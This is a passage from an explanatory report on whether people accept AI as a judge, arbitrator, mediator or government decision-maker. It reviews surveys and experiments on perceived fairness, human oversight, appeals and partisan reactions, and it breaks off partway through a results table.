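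A decision can also assist one person and burden another. The people who sleep in a new shelter would see the choice of location as help, but a shopkeeper next door might see it as punishment. Political disputes often involve such decisions, so Raviv's distinction is less useful for them than for welfare or policing.

### Can an AI judge seem fair?

In The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict*, a survey of 2,002 Americans from spring 2023, 43 per cent said they would prefer an AI judge to a human one at a court hearing. In the same survey, 79 per cent said that courts don't provide equal justice to all. Interest in AI was especially high among respondents who had been mistreated by the justice system, a majority of whom were willing to have an AI judge. So the 43 per cent probably includes many people who were mainly expressing their low opinion of human judges.

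Experiments can separate these attitudes better by describing the same case with either a human or an AI judge. In two such experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that participants considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than the same proceedings before a human. They call this the "human-AI fairness gap".

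The researchers also varied whether the person in the case got a hearing and whether the decision was easy to interpret. Both features made the AI court seem fairer and narrowed the gap. In some circumstances, participants considered an AI court with these features no less fair than a human one. An AI court can be designed to provide both, but a human judge can also hold a hearing and explain a ruling, so people who think an AI court is fair may still prefer a human court that offers the same.

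Unexpectedly, the gap seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that only a human judge can really listen to people. If so, better performance could narrow the gap further, at least in ordinary legal cases where people agree on what an accurate result is.

Acceptance also depends on which part of a judge's work the AI does. In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) asked people about algorithms at four stages of a case: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. People generally considered algorithms fairest for gathering information. This matches the polls on political decisions, in which people mostly want AI to inform whoever decides.

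People can also be indifferent to where a legal opinion comes from. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) ran two experiments in which participants acted as jurors and chose a sentence after seeing a judgment from either a human judge or an AI. Participants were no more likely to defer to one than to the other, and they gave suspended sentences more often when there were mitigating circumstances, regardless of the source. They made the final decision themselves, so the AI's judgment was effectively advice, and they might have objected if it had been binding.

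### An AI arbitrator that both sides must choose

Arbitration is a natural place to try out AI because both sides consent to it, whereas nobody chooses their judge. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator handles construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, without live witnesses. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes these disputes as low-value. They resemble the contract disputes for which the Japanese participants were relatively open to AI.

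The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes how a case proceeds:

1. Both parties agree to use the process. If either refuses, the case goes to traditional arbitration.
2. Each party submits its claims, arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
3. The AI summarises these, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
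4. The AI writes an overview of the case, with each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
5. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyses the issues, and the arbitrator gives it feedback on the analysis.
6. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, revises it if necessary and issues it as binding.

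Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), parties who choose the process consent to let the AI "make a preliminary decision in the case". On the steps of authority, this is a decision subject to approval, though the association stresses that the AI doesn't decide cases. According to its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the human arbitrator is responsible for catching any errors, and the award is the arbitrator's own.

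The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. The American Arbitration Association monitors outcomes by comparing them with those of experienced human arbitrators, according to its *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future*. That could reveal whether the system as a whole is producing unusual awards, but a losing builder could not learn from it how closely anyone read his case.

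Showing the parties the summaries is a clever part of the design because, as Mayer Brown points out, parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator did not properly understand their evidence or arguments. Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, argues in the association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights* that repeating the parties' claims back to them can make the process fairer and the outcome easier to accept. This is plausible given the experiments on AI judges, since a correct summary is some evidence that the AI has considered a case thoroughly. It is weaker evidence that the AI will weigh the arguments well. Nobody seems to have tested whether losing parties accept these awards more readily.

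Few people have used the AI Arbitrator since it launched in November 2025. It had issued no award by March 2026, which Quinn Emanuel attributes partly to the need for both parties to agree to use it, either beforehand or once a dispute has arisen. The low use is weaker evidence of distrust of AI than it might seem. A company that owes money may want the case to take longer, which gives it a reason to refuse any faster process. Companies that add the AI Arbitrator to their contracts today may also not have a dispute for years.

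The association says the process is 20 to 25 per cent faster than traditional arbitration and at least 35 per cent cheaper. It gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing", so they may not reflect real cases. It also told Bloomberg that the system could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40 to 50 per cent.

The American Arbitration Association now offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses one party's documents to make a non-binding prediction of how an arbitrator might decide. The association hopes that sceptics who try the simulator will be more comfortable using its AI in a real dispute. The association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. But this may be because people who distrust AI avoid using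 it. The association also has an interest in the result, because it sells an AI product.

Parties may react very differently when they did not agree to the use of AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the plaintiff accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024. A federal court in California dismissed the challenge for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, without ruling on whether such use would invalidate an award. The AI Arbitrator avoids this complaint because the parties must consent first.

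It will be harder to extend this model to other disputes. The association says the system is not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases, though it expects to move into areas such as consumer and employment law. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that she expects more resistance in labour disputes because workers' rights and livelihoods are at stake. Political disputes are also harder because two companies can both consent to the process, but a town of 30,000 will never get consent from every resident, so some would be bound by a process they had refused.

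### Drafting common ground

A mediator avoids much of this difficulty by only proposing terms, which the parties can accept or reject. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion.

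Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system runs a simulated election with these rankings and shows the group the statements that do best. Members write criticisms, which the system uses to produce a revised statement.

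In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also tended to converge after the process. The successful statements reflected the majority's view but also took account of dissenting opinions. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members matched the British population demographically.

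People preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, which is a modest advantage. But a good human mediator can work with only one group at a time, while an AI could draft statements for thousands at once. It would therefore be useful even if its statements were only as good as a human's.

Agreeing on a statement is also much easier than settling a dispute. Both sides of the shelter argument might endorse a statement that the town should help homeless people, keep the building well managed and listen to the neighbours, without agreeing on where to put the shelter. A statement that narrows the choice, such as one proposing the school with a cap of 40 beds, would be the most useful, but people are also most likely to reject that kind.

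AI can also help people talk to each other without drafting an agreement for them. In a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, people who disagreed about gun control chatted online in pairs. An AI suggested more respectful wording to one person in each pair, who could use or ignore it. Their partners rated the conversation more highly, although neither side changed its mind about guns. A mediator might still see this as a success, because opponents who can talk politely are more likely to agree on a procedure, even if they never agree on the issue.

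### AI facilitators lower interest in taking part

Most of this research studied people who had already joined a discussion. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) instead examines whether people would want to join one. It reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas to match the adult population by age, gender, region and education.

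The survey covered 12 tasks involved in running a discussion among citizens, such as choosing topics, summarising contributions, checking facts and dealing with disruptive participants. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks. In three of these, chosen at random, an AI performed the task, and in the other three humans did. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part. They also rated the quality of the process, including whether it would be fair and whether it would make it hard for people like them to be heard.

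When an AI performed the task, respondents' interest was 0.30 points lower on average, and they rated the quality 0.29 points lower. This "AI penalty", as the researchers call it, is fairly small, at about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality. An organiser who switched to AI would probably lose some participants, but not all. The penalty may be somewhat exaggerated, because every respondent saw both AI and human versions and could easily guess what the study was comparing.

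People were especially reluctant to let AI summarise content, highlight and structure arguments, or combine opinions. Researchers consider these tasks the most promising for AI, and the Habermas Machine does several of them. Respondents were about as happy with AI fact-checkers as with human ones, which surprised Jungherr and Rauchfleisch because they think AI is less suited to checking facts. Perhaps people think they could verify a fact-check, while a summary of their own opinion involves a judgement about what matters.

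The penalty was smaller among people who saw AI as beneficial and among those who thought it could have human qualities such as a personality or a sense of humour. It was larger among people who worried about AI's risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch report that people with favourable attitudes showed little or no penalty, but their estimates imply that one favourable attitude is rarely enough to remove it. Someone with otherwise average attitudes would have to rate AI's risks about 1.7 standard deviations below average before the penalty disappeared. Someone who was one standard deviation more favourable than average on every attitude would show no penalty.

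### Why people might like the draft but avoid the discussion

The British and German results could easily both be true, even though they seem to conflict. The British participants compared finished texts, so they could check whether a statement included their view and decide whether they agreed with it. The German respondents had no text to read and had to guess how well an AI would do. People who expect a bland or distorted summary might stay away from a process whose results they would have liked.

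Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest a similar explanation, that people may become more supportive once they have experienced AI facilitation. General experience with AI doesn't seem to be enough, since people in their data who used AI more often had only a slightly smaller penalty on interest and no smaller penalty on quality. Trying an AI mediator may be more persuasive than using a chatbot at work, but the German survey could not test this. Like its respondents, most citizens have to decide whether to attend before they have seen an AI run anything.

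Selection bias could also explain part of the difference. People chose to take part in the Habermas Machine experiments, so those who most dislike the idea of an AI mediator may not have signed up. Their absence would make the AI's statements look more popular than they would be in the general population.

People may also want more from a discussion than a good statement. A resident at a town hall meeting might want the mayor to hear how worried she is, and her neighbours to see that the mayor is listening. An AI can include her worry in an excellent summary without giving her either. In that case, experience with AI mediation would convince her that it writes well but would not make her any keener to attend. In the ninth Global Dialogue, many people wanted AI to help them prepare for decisions but few would send one to a meeting in their place, which is consistent with this explanation.

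An experiment could separate these explanations by inviting people to a real discussion and randomly telling them that either a human or an AI would run it. All groups would then receive statements from the same source. If fewer people came when told an AI would run it, but those who came liked the statements just as much, better statements would not solve the problem.

Even a small drop in attendance could affect the result if the people who stay home disagree with those who come. Suppose the town invites residents to an AI-run discussion about the shelter, and the neighbours who distrust AI ignore the invitation. The AI could then write a statement that everyone in the room supports, and the council might assume the whole town supports it too. The absent neighbours would have good reason to reject the statement, even if the AI had treated everyone who came fairly.

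## Does keeping a human in control make AI authority acceptable?

People are more willing to accept AI decisions when humans keep the final say, but how much more is uncertain. In the EU budget experiment, approval by politicians removed most of the AI's disadvantage in perceived legitimacy. In an experiment on British visas and parking permits, giving humans a larger share of the decision hardly mattered, while a right of appeal mattered a lot. Neither experiment fully tests the idea from the 2022 surveys that people will give AI power as long as humans are ultimately in control, because neither separates a wish for human control over AI from a wish for a check on any decision-maker, human or AI.

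### What a proper test needs

Suppose researchers tell half of a group of residents that a council officer chose the site for the homeless shelter, and tell the other half that an AI did. Within each half, they tell some residents that the decision is final and others that three elected councillors can reverse it. The table uses invented numbers to show how many residents might accept the decision in each of the four groups.

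| Who decides | Nobody can reverse it | Councillors can reverse it | Effect of the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council officer | 60% | 68% | +8 points |
| AI | 30% | 55% | +25 points |

Residents liked the AI's decision 25 points more when councillors could reverse it, but they also liked the officer's decision 8 points more, even though a human had made it. People may simply prefer decisions that somebody can correct. The extra effect of human control when an AI decides is therefore 17 points, the difference between the two gains, which statisticians call an interaction. A researcher who studied only the AI's decisions would put the effect of human control at 25 points. If the officer's decision had also gained 25 points, the extra effect would be zero, and residents would just want a check on every decision maker.

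The table also shows that the AI started 30 points behind the officer and is still 13 points behind when councillors can reverse both decisions. Those 13 points reflect objections to AI that this kind of control does not remove. The 55 per cent is the relevant figure for a mayor who wants to know whether residents will go along with the AI, but a psychologist who wants to know why they object needs the 17-point reduction in the gap.

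The AI's job, the councillors and their powers all have to stay the same in both versions. Even then, the subtraction can be misleading if acceptance of human decisions is already very high. If 92 per cent of residents accepted the officer's decision without review, review could add at most 8 percentage points, however much residents valued it.

### Budgets and wind turbines

The EU budget experiment compared politicians alone, AI alone, and politicians who passed the AI's suggestions. Compared with AI alone, involving politicians raised input legitimacy by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, throughput legitimacy by 0.28 and acceptance of the decision by 0.37. This removed about half of the AI's disadvantage relative to politicians alone on input legitimacy, four-fifths of it on throughput legitimacy and all of it on acceptance. It did not significantly raise people's expectations that the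 decision would reach its goals.

The AI only made suggestions when politicians were involved, so it is unclear how much of this came from the politicians having the final say. There was also no group in which a second body had to approve the politicians' own budget, so the effect of requiring approval for an AI's decision can't be compared with the effect of requiring it for a human's.

The drop in input legitimacy is odd because it was already low. Participants rated their influence at only 1.90 out of 5 when politicians decided alone. They evidently felt that even a remote EU politician gives them more of a voice than an AI does, and having politicians approve the AI's budget only partly restored that voice. The description of the AI may have contributed to this. Participants read that the AI would use all available data to produce "optimal results", but not what it would count as optimal,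 and a politician's approval of the finished budget would not tell them who had set its goals.

In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) used the same measures to study where to build wind turbines, a decision much more like the shelter dispute. Many Germans favour wind power but object to turbines near their homes, and lawsuits can delay projects. In the summer of 2022, the study recruited 1,205 Germans to match the population by age, gender and education. Each read about one of two ways to choose the sites. Either a council of citizens selected suitable areas, or an AI proposed them using technical and geographical data and information about local acceptance. In both cases, a regional authority had to approve the result.

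Humans had the final say in every version of the experiment, which compared a human proposer with an AI one. In the invented table, this corresponds to comparing 68 with 55 per cent. Input legitimacy was 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale when the AI proposed the sites. The other differences were at most 0.06 points and not significant. So when a human authority has to approve the result, people may care little whether an AI or a group of humans drew up the proposal, except when they think about their own say in the decision.

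Even the difference in input legitimacy may have little to do with AI. A citizens' council gives residents an unusually large role, and Lünich and colleagues point out that German planners don't routinely use one. The AI might have done better against an ordinary planning office. The comparison with a council also makes the other results more striking, because respondents considered the AI process about as fair, satisfactory and appropriate as one in which citizens deliberated.

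Respondents' views on wind power mattered far more than who proposed the sites. Respondents whose attitude to wind power was one point more favourable scored about 0.88 points higher on accepting and agreeing with the decision. Replacing the AI with the council raised that score by 0.06 points.

To test whether people accept AI more readily in an emergency, Lünich and colleagues also had half the respondents read a statement in which Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, called energy a weapon. The statement had no significant effect on any kind of legitimacy, with or without AI. But Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and respondents who didn't read the statement already thought national security played some part in the decision, so the experiment could not compare attitudes during a crisis with attitudes in normal times.

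These results are much more favourable to AI than German polling, where only about 15 per cent support using AI in political decisions. Lünich and colleagues suggest that people judge a specific proposal more pragmatically than an abstract idea. The regional authority's approval may also have reassured participants, whereas someone asked about "AI in political decisions" can easily imagine that nobody will check the result.

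Shared decisions may also succeed because people expect different strengths from humans and AIs. *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) varied whether an expert on ethical decisions was a human or an AI, and whether it advised or decided. Participants considered the human experts more morally trustworthy but less capable. If people think this way about public decisions, having an AI do the analysis and a human approve it could seem better than relying on either alone.

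### An experiment with all four groups

Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, came closer to fully testing this question. Participants in their online experiment could rely on an algorithm or on an equally accurate human. When they had to delegate the decision completely, 66 per cent preferred the algorithm, and the figure was 7 percentage points higher when they could stay involved.

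Participants chose between an algorithm and a human in both cases, so the 7-point increase already reflects how much more control added to the algorithm's appeal than to the human's. If control had made both options equally more attractive, the share who preferred the algorithm would not have changed. The increase suggests that people value control somewhat more when an algorithm decides, as the human-control hypothesis predicts. But the increase is small, and most participants preferred the algorithm even without any control.

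The experiment still differs from a political dispute in two ways. First, the accuracy of the recommendations could be measured, but there is no such measure for choosing between a quiet street and a short walk to the clinic. Second, the participants themselves kept control. In a dispute over a proposed shelter, councillors would have the final say over the AI, and a neighbour of the shelter may not have voted for them.

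### Human involvement against accuracy, cost and appeals

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, compared human involvement with other features of an AI system. In December 2019, they showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of systems for processing permits and asked which they preferred. Everyone considered work visas. Half then considered parking permits based on where people lived, which gave officials little discretion, and the other half considered parking permits based on need and caring responsibilities, which gave officials a lot.

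The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a system in this conjoint experiment, in percentage points relative to the alternative in brackets.

| Feature | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time (80%) | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Costs £100 per application (£10) | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal (appeal possible) | −9 | −11 | −12 |
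| Personal data not shared (shared with other departments) | – | +7 | +8 |
| Private company developed the algorithm (Home Office) | −5 | – | – |
| No information on how the algorithm works (available on request) | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Humans make 75% of the decision (none of it) | +4 | +3 | +1 |

People were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a visa system if humans made 75 per cent of the decision than if the algorithm made all of it. Removing the right to appeal made them 9 points less likely to choose a visa system. For parking permits, the effects of human involvement were even smaller and statistically weak, while the effects of an appeal were larger.

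The size of an effect depends on the options researchers offer. Moving from 80 to 99 per cent accuracy prevents 19 mistakes in every 100 decisions, and people would surely have cared less about moving from 97 to 99. This matters less for human involvement, because going from none to 75 per cent covers most of the possible range. However, every system included an algorithm, so people who wanted no AI could not express that preference.

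A person can also be involved in a decision without having the final say. People who read that an algorithm made 25 per cent of a decision may have imagined it handling a quarter of the applications, or contributing a quarter of each applicant's score. The descriptions did not specify whose decision would stand if the official and the algorithm disagreed. The percentages do not settle this, because an official could make a quarter of the decision and be able to overrule the algorithm, or make three-quarters and not have the final say. Even in the version where the algorithm made the whole decision, an administrator "processes the application".

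An appeal is closer to a final say because it lets someone reverse a decision. The descriptions didn't specify that a human would hear the appeal, though most people probably assumed so. If they did, the experiment suggests that people care more about being able to get a decision changed than about how much of the original decision a human made.

Horvath and colleagues expected human involvement to make up for a system's faults, so that people would mind the lack of an appeal less if officials made most of the decision. They found little evidence of this. People seem to want an appeal even when humans run most of the process, so a proper test has to include review of human decisions.

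For parking permits based on need, people slightly preferred systems in which humans made 25 per cent of the decision to ones in which humans made more. Horvath and colleagues describe this as a wish to cap human involvement. The result is statistically weak, but it is plausible that people worry officials with discretion will favour their friends.

A permit application differs from a dispute over a shelter because one applicant can get a visa without anyone else having to lose. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with a contested decision and state exactly who can overrule whom.

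### How much control people want

Other surveys ask people directly how much control humans should keep. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and a similar number in summer 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven kinds of decision: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing illness, choosing job candidates to interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing prisoners. The table shows the share of respondents who chose each option, averaged across the seven decisions.

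| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| An AI decides, and a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with advice from an AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Baumann and colleagues combine the two middle rows into "human-AI collaboration", which about two-thirds of people favoured in 2023. This hides the difference between letting an AI advise and letting it decide. Only about a third of the 2023 answers were for letting an AI decide, and four-fifths of those included a human check. In the other two-thirds, people preferred a human decision to an AI decision checked by a human, so human control was not enough to make AI authority most people's first choice.

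Because respondents chose the option they thought best, these numbers understate how many would tolerate an AI decision that a human checks. Responses also varied widely between decisions, which the averages don't show. Only about 3 per cent accepted AI without human oversight for decisions to end therapy. In the second survey, about 40 per cent wanted only humans involved in high-impact decisions such as hiring or releasing prisoners.

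Between the two surveys, the share who wanted no AI involvement rose by more than 7 percentage points, and support for AI decisions with a human check fell by 4 points. In a separate question about how acceptable AI decisions were, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 per cent. By the second survey, 96 per cent of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45 per cent had tried it. Swiss acceptance of AI decisions therefore fell as chatbots became popular. Chatbots may have contributed to the fall, but media coverage of AI's risks and other events could also explain it. Acceptance among university graduates was fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. The second survey is more than three years old, and opinion could have changed since.

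### More trust, less control

People can trust a government more for using AI and still feel that they are losing control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed this in an experiment with 1,198 people in the UK. Each participant read three short texts, about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. A text described either how humans currently do the work or how an AI could do it more efficiently. Some of the AI texts added one of three risks:

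- the government becomes dependent on the AI and loses the staff and skills to do without it
- people cannot fully challenge the AI's decisions
- nobody can properly assess how the AI reaches its decisions

Average trust in government was higher when participants read only about the AI's benefits (3.71) than when they read about human officials (3.21). But their sense that the country was losing control over important decisions also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. Adding any of the three risks raised this sense of lost control to about 5.4 and reduced trust below its level for human officials. After reading about dependency, 82 per cent felt a loss of control, compared with 45 per cent after reading about human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of those who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI.

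All three risks can make a human's final say worthless. If a council has dismissed its planning staff, it can legally overrule an AI but may have nobody who can work out an alternative. If residents can't challenge a decision, the councillors may never hear what was wrong with it. If nobody can see how the AI weighed the evidence, the councillors won't know when to intervene. The strong reactions suggest people care whether control is real, at least once somebody points out it might not be.

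Wuttke and colleagues describe a possible "failure by success", in which governments win support for AI through early efficiency gains and lose it as people learn about the risks. The experiment cannot show whether people would learn about the risks in practice, or whether they would react as strongly to a gradual change as to a paragraph describing it.

The experiment has the same gap as the EU budget study. No participants read a text describing human officials as opaque, hard to challenge or impossible to replace, although many people would describe their tax office this way. Such a text might have lowered trust just as much. The experiment also didn't describe a government using AI that kept its staff, published its reasons and let people appeal, so it isn't clear whether better safeguards would restore the sense of control that even the favourable description of AI reduced.

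### A test with judges and weapons

Chan and Kurtis's registered experiment on AI judges and weapons should provide better evidence on how much people value oversight. They planned to offer better performance, more equal treatment and lower costs, and to ask participants how much of one benefit they would give up for another. Someone might accept an AI judge that treats defendants 10 per cent more equally but refuse one that only saves money. If oversight makes people accept smaller improvements in fairness but not smaller savings, this would suggest that they object to using an AI judge to save money even when a human can overrule it.

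The researchers also gave participants a choice with some real consequences. They set aside $100 for an organisation that opposes AI in the relevant field, such as Stop Killer Robots. Participants could keep the donation at $100 and receive a bonus of 75 cents, raise or lower it by $50 for a bonus of 50 cents, or cancel or double it for no bonus. Only one randomly selected participant's choice would count, so with 1,500 participants, expressing an opinion by doubling the donation would cost each of them an expected 0.05 cents.

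Even this design lacks one of the four groups. Chan and Kurtis vary oversight only for the AI, so they cannot measure and subtract the effect of adding oversight to a human judge. The comparison is also uneven because litigants can already appeal many rulings by human judges, so an autonomous AI judge may lose support partly because it removes a familiar safeguard.

The registration dates the study to 15 to 29 May 2026, but Chan and Kurtis do not appear to have published results yet. They also ask participants how much they trust the federal government, AI companies, and the courts or the military. The answers could show whether oversight reassures everyone or only people who trust the overseers.

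### The label and the substance

A council could advertise "human oversight" while providing little of it. To test whether people would notice, researchers could promise everyone human oversight but vary the details. One version could describe a reviewer who spends a minute on each case and reverses one decision in a thousand, and another a reviewer who spends an hour and reverses one in ten. If people accepted both equally, they would be responding to the label rather than to how much oversight the reviewer provides.

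Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a political dispute, but studies of other decisions provide some indirect evidence. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports a study in which 267 people judged how fairly an algorithm handled loan applications. People considered the procedure fairer when applicants could contest the decision, but the study found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. With so few participants, it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is consistent with the British permit experiment, in which people also valued being able to challenge a decision more than knowing that a human was somewhere in the process.

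In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked people about decisions on policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees, varying how much of the work humans and machines did. People strongly preferred procedures that humans and machines shared, with a lot of human involvement, but seemed to care little whether a human did all the work or a computer did most of it. They seemed to prefer more human control because they expected it to make decisions more accurate.

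According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), people are typically bad at judging when to depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Sele and Chugunova likewise found that keeping a human in the loop made decisions less accurate, though it made people more willing to use the algorithm. Some of the acceptance gained by giving a human the final say may therefore depend on overestimating what reviewers can do.

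According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, human overseers under the EU's AI Act are supposed to catch an AI's mistakes, which lowers the risk and so gives the public a reason to trust the system. But if the public trusts a system just because it is labeled as having human oversight, they will trust it whether or not the overseers catch its mistakes.

Accuracy can't be the only reason to want a human to have the final say in a dispute about values. When residents disagree about how much quiet streets should count, a councillor's answer is no more accurate than the AI's. But residents can vote the councillor out, and she has to defend her choice in public. A council that promises human control over the shelter decision should therefore be clear about whether it is offering accuracy or accountability. If its reviewers only check for factual mistakes, residents who care about how much each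 concern counts gain no control over that.

People who have used an AI system in a public process may be more likely to ask for specific ways to check it. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants who spoke to an AI interviewer and saw its summaries of people's experiences wanted to know how the developers had built the system and tested it for bias. Some feared that it would change their words and wanted to check the summaries against the transcripts. That request is more specific than a demand for "human oversight", and it would be much harder to satisfy just by saying that a human is in control. Participants were happy for AI to collect and combine people's views but did not want it to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high.

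### Who should be in control?

When an AI acts for one person, it is fairly clear who should control it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on the sixth Global Dialogue, which asked more than a thousand people about AI agents, systems that can make bookings, move money or negotiate for their users. For high-stakes tasks such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, about eight in ten preferred an agent that asks permission before acting, even if this made it slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94 per cent wanted a person to step in when the AI makes a mistake.

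These answers show that many people would give up some speed to keep control, but they are hard to apply to a dispute. An agent that books a flight can ask its user for permission, but an AI that chooses a site for the shelter would have to ask both the neighbours and the charities. If it needed permission from both, it would only be a mediator. The town can give it decision power only by letting it act without one side's permission, and then somebody else must hold the final say.

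In the same dialogue, people trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second. Social media platforms, elected representatives and civil servants came last, so the people most likely to have the final say over a public AI are among the least trusted. Trust also differed between regions. About a third of participants in Asia generally trusted AI companies, and confidence in government there was lower. Europeans were more inclined to trust public institutions than technology companies. A promise that a ministry will supervise an AI might therefore reassure more people in Germany than in some Asian countries.

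The survey in Britain and Japan suggested that people who have little trust in officials don't necessarily want AI to replace them. Most participants in the dialogue thought the companies that build AI should bear the main responsibility for what it does, ahead of users and regulators. This view is about who should answer for mistakes, and many of the same people would presumably object if those companies had the final say over public decisions.

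Officials may overestimate how reassuring their involvement is. *AI in the Public Eye* describes an experiment in which 932 Finnish civil servants judged the use of an algorithm to assess families' needs in child welfare. They considered the process much more legitimate when humans were involved and when the authority disclosed that it used an algorithm. But civil servants would be the humans involved, so they have more reason than most people to trust that safeguard. The researchers planned to repeat the experiment with ordinary citizens, whom they expected to be more reluctant to let an algorithm decide.

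People may also want a human reviewer because they hope to influence one. People subject to an algorithm's decision usually want a human to review it rather than another algorithm. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that this is because people see humans as easier to sway, and so expect a better chance of getting what they want. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Interacting with the reviewer was important because it let people exert influence and make sure the reviewer understood them.

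This motive is fairly harmless when someone appeals against a refused loan, because the bank is the only other party. In a dispute between residents, both sides will try to influence the reviewer. The neighbours might feel reassured if the final say belongs to a councillor who lives on their street and takes their calls, but the charities would have good reason to prefer the AI.

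## Do people accept AI decisions that go against their own side?

People accept an AI's verdict less readily when it goes against their politics, but they often react to human judges and governments the same way. AI fact-checkers can persuade people whose side they contradict, which is some evidence that an AI could serve as a neutral third party. But both sides of a political dispute would have to see the AI as neutral for this to work, and Americans of both parties think most chatbots' answers lean towards the Democrats.

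The losing side's reaction matters most, because a procedure settles a dispute only if the losers go along with it. If an AI decides that the school should be used for the homeless shelter, the charities will probably accept the decision whatever they think of AI. The neighbours would have to accept a result they didn't want, and they may not have wanted an AI to make the decision.

### Losing in court or at the polls

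Whether people like the outcome has a large effect on how they judge decisions made by humans. After an election, supporters of losing parties tend to be less satisfied with democracy than supporters of winning parties. In 2019 Peter Esaiasson and colleagues reported that people's acceptance of a decision depended much more on getting the result they preferred than on how the decision was made.

A fair process can still help people accept a decision that goes against their side. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts. Their views of these authorities depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether they got what they wanted.

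Fair treatment seems to help less in moral disputes. In 2002 Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen studied Americans' reactions to the case of Elián González, a Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami wanted to stop him returning to his father. People with strong moral convictions about the case judged the fairness of what happened largely by whether they agreed with the result.

Some evidence on AI fits the same pattern. In the German wind turbine experiment, attitudes to wind power affected acceptance far more than whether an AI or a citizens' council proposed the sites. In the 2022 surveys, people agreed less with mechanisms that ruled against their view on abortion, even when wise humans ran them. So people who reject an AI's decision against their side do not necessarily object to AI.

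### Verdicts on judges and loan managers

*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) tested whether people judge an AI's verdict by its politics. In three preregistered experiments, 804 people read about organisations that used a reliable AI to look for unusual patterns in employees' decisions. In one scenario, the AI found that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples, a finding that fits liberal views. In another, it found that a judge ruled against polluting companies unusually often, a finding that fits conservative views.

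In the first two experiments, participants rated whether someone should investigate the employee, whether they trusted the AI's judgement and whether the AI was fair. In the third, the AI had already prompted an investigation, and participants rated whether the employer should suspend the employee until the investigation ended. This experiment also measured attitudes to LGBTQ+ rights and environmental protection directly, and participants rated separately whether it was fair to use an AI and whether its recommendation was fair.

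The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each answer depended on whether the verdict matched the participant's views. For example, 0.31 means that when participants were one unit further to the right, their willingness to act on conservative verdicts was 0.31 standard deviations higher relative to liberal ones. "Unclear" marks estimates that could easily be zero.

| Answer | First experiment | Second experiment | Third, LGBTQ+ rights | Third, environment |
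|---|---|---|---|---|
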